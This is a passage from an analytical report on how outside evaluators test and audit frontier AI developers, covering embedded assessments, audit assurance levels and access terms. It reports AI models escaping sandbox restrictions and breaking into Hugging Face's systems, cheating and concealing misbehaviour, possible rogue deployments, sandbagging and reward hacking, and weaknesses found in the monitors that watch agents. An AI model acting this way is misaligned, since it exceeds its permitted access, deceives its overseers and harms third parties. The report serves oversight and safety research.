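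These cases also don't show that internal testers are more skilled. Internal testers see each model first and can test it throughout training, so they will usually be the first to find a fault that either group could find. They also report to the people who decide on the release. Outside testers typically start near the end, after the developer has dealt with the problems it knows about.

### What selection and publication rules do to the record

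The public record covers only some developers well. METR has evaluated models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but all 12 of the evaluation reports it lists as produced in partnership with companies are on OpenAI or Anthropic models. Companies that allow detailed outside reports expose more of their faults, so comparing companies by their published problems can make the more open ones look worse.

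OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, as they had for its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR said it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of their review. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

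METR had good reason to accept the condition, because it could have concluded less about the model without confidential information from OpenAI. METR was still able to publish an unflattering account of a model that cheated and tried to conceal its misbehaviour. Readers have to trust METR about what the review removed, and METR has to trust OpenAI's attestations.

Sato, who works at METR, said the GPT-5 redactions covered some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI, and further details and exact wording from the assurance checklist. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions. The exact wording still matters, because an attestation that is true in a narrow sense can be false in a broader one. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI had promised.

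In one of the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. By then several newer models will have replaced the one tested, so such a clause helps researchers studying past decisions more than people deciding whether to use the model.

Most evidence about the effects of outside testing comes from developers, which introduces a further bias. A developer has a reason to publicise a finding it acted on and much less reason to mention one it rejected. The published examples therefore show that outside findings can change a safeguard or a method, but not how often developers act on them.

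The public record may also omit the cases in which outside testers had the most influence. Developers publish outside results mainly in system cards, which normally accompany a launch. If a tester's private warning led a developer to abandon a model, the developer might never publish a system card for it, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent the tester from describing the warning.

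## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

In early 2026 METR began to assess developers as well as individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Each shared its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

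### One report on four developers

METR wanted to know whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

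An ordinary pre-release test can measure means and, less reliably, motive, because both are properties of the model. Opportunity depends on the monitoring, permissions and security inside the company, which a tester can't observe just by connecting to the model.

METR concluded that the agents in use that February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that they lacked the means to make one robust enough to survive serious efforts to find it and shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It based its judgement on its own tests of the shared models, public evidence and what the companies had told it.

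METR had more control over this report than over its reports on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI staff had to approve. It first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then decided which of their non-public information it could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

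Any company could leave the pilot, for any reason and without public notice, until it approved the release of its information. Readers of the published report therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew after a bad result. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

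METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to weigh, but the absence of criticism is weak evidence about a company.

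### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

An Anthropic employee separately proposed that METR work inside the company. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks there attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research institute GovAI, counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

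METR had three weeks, no more time than it had with GPT-5, but it could now test the live system around the model. An outsider can attack a working monitor to see whether it fails, but can't do the same with a developer's attestation that it monitors its agents well.

The second placement followed a security breach. During internal testing, OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to investigate how the agents had behaved.

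The investigators were in OpenAI's offices, but according to the GovAI paper, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Every ordinary pre-release tester can query the model. Without that ability, the investigators could study what the agents had done, but could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to find out why. There was also so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

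In response to the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring, CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* reports. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The breach was not the only reason for caution, because OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach its "Critical" cyber threshold. The article does not attribute the pause to the outside investigators.

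### Why a final checkpoint comes too late

The breach became the central example in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the incident, because it happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do serious harm inside a company long before release, for instance by trying to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Finally, Apollo argues that models may recognise when they are being tested.

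METR had made the same point about timing after testing GPT-5, and it is hard to dispute. But tests of a finished model can still give warning of similar behaviour in later models. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its exercise, although the simulations did not show whether OpenAI's own restrictions would have contained it.

Apollo's argument shows that someone has to look inside the company during development, but not that an embedded evaluator would have prevented the breach. Whether embedding would help depends on what the evaluator is allowed to examine. An evaluator assigned to review alignment tests, for example, might never examine the network restrictions that failed.

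### The September promises

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. He considered them key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

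OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors ten days after Altman's promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, describes a plan built on safety claims, which are specific assertions that can be checked against evidence. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and includes a statement of the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the case and whether OpenAI's staff met the case's conditions. They would also look for training methods that reward deception.

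OpenAI expected several assessors to take different parts of this work according to their expertise. That is a sensible way to use specialists, but no single assessor would necessarily see all of it. The principles also gave developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

METR reached an arrangement with Anthropic in October and published a report in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models autonomously.

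### What parity with staff would require

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators have the same access as internal staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. This is more exact than "employee-like access", because a developer's employees do not all see the same things. The paper also recommends that the developer provide anything further the evaluators ask for unless it has a specific reason not to, and that it tell them the reason if it refuses.

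A relative standard has an advantage over a fixed list of permissions because it entitles outsiders to any new tool or better way to elicit a model's abilities that the internal team gets. But outsiders can't tell whether they have the same access unless they know what the internal team has. Parity also doesn't fix weaknesses that both teams share, such as overlooking the same test.

GovAI and its co-authors divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They start with what evaluators should examine, and recommend testing at least three areas. The first is whether monitors cover the important activity of internal agents and whether staff act on the monitors' warnings. The second is whether agents can get around the limits on what they may do. The third is whether models stay aligned throughout development and whether current alignment methods are likely to work on stronger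 models.

Evaluators could gather information by using internal systems, reading documents such as incident reports, and talking to staff in interviews, meetings or messaging channels. These sources complement one another. For example, an agent's logs may show that it ignored an instruction, while an engineer may know that the same thing happened in an earlier run that nobody wrote up.

The paper recommends continuous assessment, so that evaluators can follow new models and check whether fixes keep working. Until that is feasible, it considers periodic reviews of flexible length acceptable. Reviews could take place whenever the developer invites evaluators, on a schedule, after an incident or major change, or unannounced. If the developer alone chooses the date, it can prepare for the visit or avoid being reviewed at a bad time.

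The fifth question concerns the terms of the assessment, including access rights, security rules, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection. GovAI wants developers and evaluators to agree on these terms in advance so that they don't have to negotiate during an emergency, when evaluators may have only days to investigate.

Public disclosure could range from nothing to a detailed report. The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, with the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

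GovAI wants one senior employee to be formally accountable for the developer's response to a serious finding, and unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. Later, the most serious unresolved concerns would also go to a government body.

Developers have reasons to resist some of this. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, may uncover misconduct that creates legal trouble, and will take up employees' time. GovAI suggests supervision, separate work areas, vetting, limits on what evaluators take away, and waiting periods before they can work for a competitor. It also argues that a developer can protect sensitive systems better on its own premises than over a remote connection. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections, so the practical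 problems are familiar.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Apollo agreed to send six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They would examine whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. The work covers four claims set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026):

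- Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and attacks find no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring would detect reasoning that leads to it.

Apollo holds that a developer can continue safely only if it can make all four claims confidently. Each is hard to prove because it is general, so one counterexample would refute it. The first claim shows why Apollo wants to see training. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly put graders' preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning proceeds. A tester with only the last checkpoint could see the result of such a trend, but not when it began or what caused it.

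METR's first assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from it. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed to another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and those for the other assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

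Transluce has a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer without giving the public an independent judgement of them.

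The table compares the GovAI paper's recommendations with the terms that Apollo and Transluce have described.

| Subject | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring, security controls and alignment, with any further information on request unless there is a specific reason to refuse | Apollo: selected models, checkpoints and records. Transluce: a handful of models and selected alignment evaluations, with OpenAI deciding on further requests |
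| Compute | The same access to relevant infrastructure as comparable staff | Apollo: the tools and compute needed for independent tests. Transluce: OpenAI pays for compute and supplies the devices |
| Redaction | A narrow right to remove sensitive information | Apollo: OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce: no publication of results on internal-only models |
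| Staff conversations | Interviews, meetings and messaging channels | Apollo: free discussion only with approved staff. Transluce: no interviews listed |
| Disputes | A senior employee, then the board or another oversight body | Transluce: a contact at OpenAI, then executives and a board committee, which it can also approach directly |

The ban on Transluce publishing results from internal-only models matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. If Transluce found a similar tendency in an unreleased model, it could not tell the public. The complete report would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company would see it.

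Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could look for this in the training records, if it has access to them. Otherwise, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how its conclusions were limited as a result, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

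### The dispute over access

Transluce said its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, which is hard to do using documents the company has selected.

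If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees with the most worrying information, since they may be the least willing to let their employer know they want to talk.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face breach, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak has direct knowledge of such work, but he may also have a grievance, because OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees before it announced the pilots.

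OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. This plan partly supports OpenAI's description of the pilots as a beginning.

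Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI did not mention that commitment. It presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, which they could do without meeting Altman's.

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

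OpenAI's published description doesn't make clear whether Apollo's access is limited to one part of training. OpenAI offers Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data, and both words could be read narrowly. The description also lists monitoring records and evaluation results, which seem to go beyond one part of training.

A made-up example shows how much the answer matters. Suppose there is a 30% probability that a model's training rewarded subversion, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of four parts of the training. Suppose also that Apollo would catch the fault 90% of the time if it examined the right part. If Apollo examined all four parts and found nothing, the probability would fall to about 4%. If it examined only one and found nothing, the probability would still be about 25%, and assigning more people or time to that part would barely lower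 it.

### Which gaps embedding closes

Embedded evaluators gain most in access to information. They can examine training records, intermediate checkpoints and monitoring logs that ordinary testers know about only through attestations, if at all. They can also learn from staff which harness suits the model. For METR's risk report, the four companies also shared the models they were using internally as well as those they were about to sell, which closed part of the gap in model versions.

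Evaluators working inside the developer can also get much more time. The four-month project has about 87 weekdays, nearly 30 times the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. Six people working full time would spend about 4,000 hours on it, compared with the 240 hours UK AISI's blue team had for its sandbagging game. Transluce's six-week pilot also exceeds the EU Code's minimum of 20 business days for ordinary tests, although it runs over the Christmas holidays.

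Even with equal access to information, outside evaluators would have fewer staff and less compute than the developer. Transluce's terms state that OpenAI will pay for compute but do not specify how much. They allow Transluce to use some of its own tools and evaluations on the models but do not mention fine-tuning, which in controlled experiments was often the best way to reveal hidden abilities. METR's terms are more promising in this respect because they provide for elicitation experiments, within the resources OpenAI agrees to.

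Outsiders also have less influence over the developer's decisions. An internal team reports to the people who can delay a model, while an embedded evaluator can make its case to them and then publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. GovAI has proposed a public response to each set of recommendations, which would at least let readers see when a developer had rejected any of them.

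Embedding also makes evaluators more dependent on their host. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and it provides their workspace, devices and computing infrastructure. It can refuse requests for more access partway through the work. If relations break down, an evaluator who loses a place inside the company loses access to the evidence, while a tester with an ordinary customer account can continue testing the public version.

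Transluce, like METR, has limited one form of this dependence by refusing payment for its assessment. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI is still both a possible buyer and the subject of Goodfire's work.

Evaluators can counter some of this dependence by publishing the conditions they worked under. Transluce plans to report every request for access, whether OpenAI granted it, and how any refusal affected its conclusions. Apollo has also negotiated the right to explain its limitations. Meinke complained publicly only weeks after the pilot was announced.

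Most of these arrangements add little to testing for biological or cyber capability. According to Constantin, OpenAI's September principles called for assessors with grey-box access to test whether safeguards prevent a model from helping with biological and cyber attacks. But the November pilots concentrate on alignment, monitoring and internal use. The GovAI paper has the same focus because its authors consider risks from internal use urgent, practical to assess now and especially suited to on-site work.

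Embedding outside evaluators could also improve capability tests. An embedded biology team could fine-tune a model under the developer's security controls and read the internal team's transcripts for faults in its test harness. It could then try methods the internal team missed, with enough time to repeat the ones that failed.

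## Whether outside testing is an independent check or a spot audit

Experts disagree about the purpose of outside testing, and so about how much weight to give it when testers find nothing wrong. Developers mostly see it as an addition to their own testing. Many evaluators think it is too shallow to support a developer's claims unless access improves. Some researchers worry less about access than about the questions testers ask. Meanwhile, legislators and governments have begun to require or encourage audits.

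### Extra expertise and different methods

Developers start from the fact that internal teams know their own models best. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outsiders can help these teams by confirming that the developer's tests were sound and support its conclusions, by testing the same safety claims with their own methods, and by supplying specialist knowledge, or extra staff when the internal team is busy. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, with independent methods added as models get closer.

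A small outside team can contribute a great deal by finding what the internal team missed. UK AISI found a fault in GPT-5.5's safeguards without having OpenAI's resources. Some outside work needs hardly any compute. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, outsiders trace the developer's reasoning from its test results to its safety conclusions and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research is an example.

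The Forum accepts, though, that reviewing documents about test methods cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests. To find those, someone has to repeat the tests, which takes a lot of time and compute and may require technology that the developer cannot safely share.

This view's weakness is that it mainly describes how outside testing helps the developer. A biologist who writes harder questions for an internal team improves the developer's test but doesn't check its result. In the Forum's account, developers also decide when to involve outsiders and how deeply. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, so they have an interest in keeping that control.

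In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note that speed and commercial pressure can leave well-meaning developers with blind spots. A developer may overlook the same areas when it chooses what outsiders examine.

### More of the model or more of the company

Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that testers who can only query a model cannot audit it rigorously. Hurel and colleagues summarise some of their reasons. Such testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misidentify what caused an output because they know little about the model's design. Casper and co-authors therefore wanted testers to have white-box access and information about details such as training and safety filters.

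Apollo Research (2026) points out that this argument would be stronger if models behaved well only when they suspected they were being tested. Running the same test 1,000 more times would then only produce more examples of good behaviour.

The escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in summer 2026 are another reason to give outside testers deeper access. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Holz credits the companies for reporting the escapes but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the companies have disclosed every such incident.

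Experiments support part of this view. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the team limited to queries failed. But in AuditBench, tools for reading a model's internal signals often did worse than well-designed prompts, and UK AISI's blue team misjudged several models even though it had their weights.

Access to a model's weights might not have exposed the faults behind OpenAI's breach at Hugging Face, because some of them were in the company's network restrictions. "Deeper access" can mean seeing more of the model or more of the company, and the right kind depends on the claim being tested. Testers looking for a hidden ability to make pathogens may need to fine-tune the model, while those checking whether a developer monitors its agents need logs, permissions and conversations with staff.

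### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is AVERI's Miles Brundage, proposes that auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. It suggests grading these audits by how much confidence people should place in their findings, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels rise as auditors rely less on the company's word and examine more of its work.

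The last column of the table gives made-up examples of what an auditor could say about biological risk at each level.

| Level | Basis of the audit | What the auditor could say |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system. | "This model gave novices no useful help in our tests, assuming the company described its training accurately." |
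| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company. | "Records we examined ourselves support the company's account of how it manages this risk." |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems and procedures. | "We examined every part of the company that affects this risk, and few of our conclusions depend on its word." |
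| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. | "The company has not misled us about anything important to this risk." |

In January 2026 the paper placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. It recommended that level as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

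METR's test of GPT-5 fits AAL-1 well, because METR examined one model and relied on OpenAI's attestations. Its later report on four developers moved towards AAL-2 by covering monitoring and the use of agents inside the companies, but METR still depended partly on what the companies told it.

An assurance level measures confidence in the audit, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could provide good evidence that a developer's monitoring is inadequate. Customers might still mistake "AAL-2" for a safety grade, especially if a developer advertises it. The paper also warns against judging a whole company by one component, since a model that passes every biology test may still be easy to steal.

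Audit findings can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Under that rule, UK AISI's findings about GPT-5.5's safeguards would have lapsed when OpenAI changed the safeguards, and someone would have had to test the new configuration. The paper also suggests occasionally reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance, in depth, continuously running automated checks on what changes quickly, and conducting reviews after major releases or incidents.

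Several of the paper's contributors work for AVERI, METR, Apollo or Transluce, which could gain work or influence if audits became standard. The paper acknowledges that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. Its proposals would also be difficult to put into practice, because the people with the best access to a developer's systems are usually its own staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) ranks self-assessment lowest for independence but notes that privileged access can make it thorough. To reach the higher assurance levels, developers would have to give similar access to people they do not control.

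AAL-4 is not yet feasible, so auditors who support a developer's claim still have to trust the developer to some extent, though they may not need to when they refute a claim with a repeatable success.

### Why access does not guarantee evidence

Even complete access is useless if the auditor tests the wrong thing. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title and discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that developers have promised access.

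In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) recommend asking exactly what someone has claimed, what they tested and whether the two match. For example, they argue that people often use scores on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, to support inflated claims about AI's reasoning abilities, and such claims can be wrong even if the benchmark is sound.

The same mismatch can occur in a safety test, for example if outside testers use multiple-choice questions about viruses to check a claim about a model's ability to help with practical laboratory work. Giving them the model's weights would not fix this.

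A calculation shows how the requirements combine. Before the public learns of a fault, testers must examine the right area, have enough access to see the fault, use a method that detects it and be free to publish the finding. If *q*, *a*, *m* and *r* are the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeeded, the detection rate from the public's point of view is:

*d* = *q* × *a* × *m* × *r*

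If each of the four probabilities is 70%, the public learns of the fault only 24% of the time. Perfect access alone would raise this to 34%. If the probability of a fault was 30% before the test and the testers never raise false alarms, it falls to about 25% when no finding appears, or 22% with perfect access. If all four probabilities were 95%, it would fall to about 7%.

The right to publish affects the evidence as much as the test does. In METR's pilot study, a developer could withdraw without public disclosure, so readers could have assumed that no test took place when the result was bad.

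The numbers understate the value of access in one respect, because access can also improve the other steps. A tester who reads a developer's incident reports will ask better questions, and one who reads transcripts can repair a faulty test. These benefits are a good reason to grant access early, but a promise of access should not reassure anyone until testers have used it.

Torchbearer Community, an advocacy group, argues that even perfectly trustworthy warnings matter only if someone has to act on them. This is true if the aim is to stop a dangerous release. But a test can disprove a developer's claim even if the developer ignores the result, and customers, insurers and governments can then respond to the result.

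### Security, secrecy and cost

Developers have good reasons to restrict access, because some mistakes are irreversible. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequately protecting the files. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not take back the copies.

Outside organisations can also give attackers a way in. Hurel and colleagues describe how attackers stole login tokens from an AI chatbot that the software company Salesloft supplied to other businesses, then used them to take large volumes of those businesses' customer data. Safety evaluators, like software suppliers, need credentials for sensitive systems, and a small non-profit may find it hard to defend itself against government hackers.

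Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to estimate how much seven kinds of access contribute to different security risks. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous overall, with high ratings for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm and keeping access after a project ends. They rated ordinary queries among the least dangerous, but still gave them a high rating for bypassing safeguards. The ratings are rough judgements that depend on the circumstances.

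This conflicts with the evidence on elicitation. Fine-tuning looks like the most useful permission for a short test of dangerous abilities, but Hurel and colleagues put it in their riskiest category. That category also covers much more dangerous activities, such as altering a live model's safety controls. An evaluator who fine-tunes a temporary copy on the developer's own servers does not need to take the weights elsewhere, and cannot alter the public version if the developer keeps the two separate.

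Hurel and colleagues suggest protections that include isolated fine-tuning, computing environments from which nobody can export files, vetting of evaluators, records of their sessions and credentials that expire automatically. Although Google supported the research, the report recommends matching the protections to the kind of access and the purpose of the evaluation, rather than using the risks to argue for blanket restrictions.

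Evaluators have secrets to protect as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a good system has to protect both sides' secrets. If a developer sees an evaluator's private test questions, those questions could enter the training data of a later model, which might then score well because it had seen the answers.

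One approach is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that hides its contents even from the people who operate the computer. The developer would load the model and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. The hardware would release only the score, so neither side would have to show its material to the other.

Such a system would be better suited to simply rerunning a finished test than to trying to find a model's best performance. Testers often discover faults by reading transcripts, as METR did with GPT-5.4, and a score alone does not reveal them. If the hardware also releases the transcripts, the evaluator can find such faults, but the developer has to share more information.

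*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company cannot share. The auditors would then need evidence that the summary was accurate, which could be hard to get if they are investigating whether the company's AI models are honest.

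Another obstacle is that outside testing takes staff time and delays releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol 19 days apart in September 2026, less than the EU Code's 20 business days. A developer could avoid some of the delay by involving evaluators during training, as long as the evaluators also test the final version. The smallest developers would struggle most, since they have fewer people who can answer an evaluator's questions.

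### What financial auditors can do

Financial auditors also examine only part of a company. They sample its payments, ask for the invoices and contracts behind them, and may ask a bank to confirm a balance. If the company withholds important records, the auditors can refuse to give an opinion. Financial audits show that selective checks can support a judgement about the whole, provided the auditor can choose the sample and obtain the records.

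A spot audit can support a statistical conclusion because the auditor samples from a complete list. If an auditor picks 300 invoices at random from a full ledger and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the invoices contain one. Testers of a model have no complete list of the prompts, harnesses and training methods that might reveal a dangerous ability. After 300 failed attempts with one procedure, a tester knows a lot about how the model performs under that procedure, but much less about what it could do under a better one.

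The comparison works better for a developer's internal practices. Suppose a company claims that it monitors all its AI agents. An auditor could select 300 runs from the company's log and check whether the monitoring system examined each one. If it did, the auditor could put an upper limit of about 1% on the share of runs the system missed. The auditor would also need to confirm that the log was complete, for example by comparing it with records of computer use. Such a spot audit could independently support the company's claim, but similar sampling could not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

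The comparison with financial auditing fails in other ways. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas an invoice stays the same under inspection. Auditors can ask a bank to confirm a company's balance, but an AI developer usually holds most of the evidence about its own model. Accountants also have settled rules for recording income and debts. The Frontier Model Forum says that capability evaluations still lack comparable technical standards, which makes results difficult to compare.

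The consequences also differ when an auditor cannot reach a conclusion. A large company whose auditor refuses to give an opinion may have trouble with investors, lenders and regulators. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

Companies usually pay their own financial auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them, and AI auditing could have the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosing financial ties, preventing companies from shopping for favourable auditors and imposing waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors. It also proposes a body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of public companies in the United States, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

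The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to provide accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests the companies run or on outside assessors they select. This is slightly overstated, because UK AISI is publicly funded and chooses many of its own methods. But it is not fully independent of developers, because it needs their permission to test unreleased models.

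### What laws and commitments guarantee

The EU Code comes closest to covering what a useful evaluation needs. Its signatories commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as quoted by Hurel and colleagues. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. The Code does not define "appropriate" access, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about what it requires. It is clearer about time, with a usual minimum of 20 business days.

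Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), starting on 1 January 2028 the law will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. A smaller company with an equally capable model would be exempt.

A duty to commission an audit guarantees an auditor, but what the audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. A compliance audit is also narrower than a capability test, because it examines whether a company followed the rules that apply to it. If those rules allow weak tests, the company could comply fully and still miss a dangerous ability. But an auditor with the right records could discover that the company had skipped a test it promised to run, which an outsider testing the finished model would probably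 never learn.

The White House Accord relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline is for hiring the auditors, whose contracts will determine how much each can see and for how long.

Under OpenAI's November agreements, Transluce has far less time than Apollo and less freedom to publish. OpenAI says these pilots meet the Accord's commitments, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If they do, a developer can satisfy the Accord without giving every assessor enough time or freedom to provide an independent check.

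Several bills before Congress also provide for outside evaluators. None is law, so for now they give evaluators no right to enter a company, see its records or test its models.

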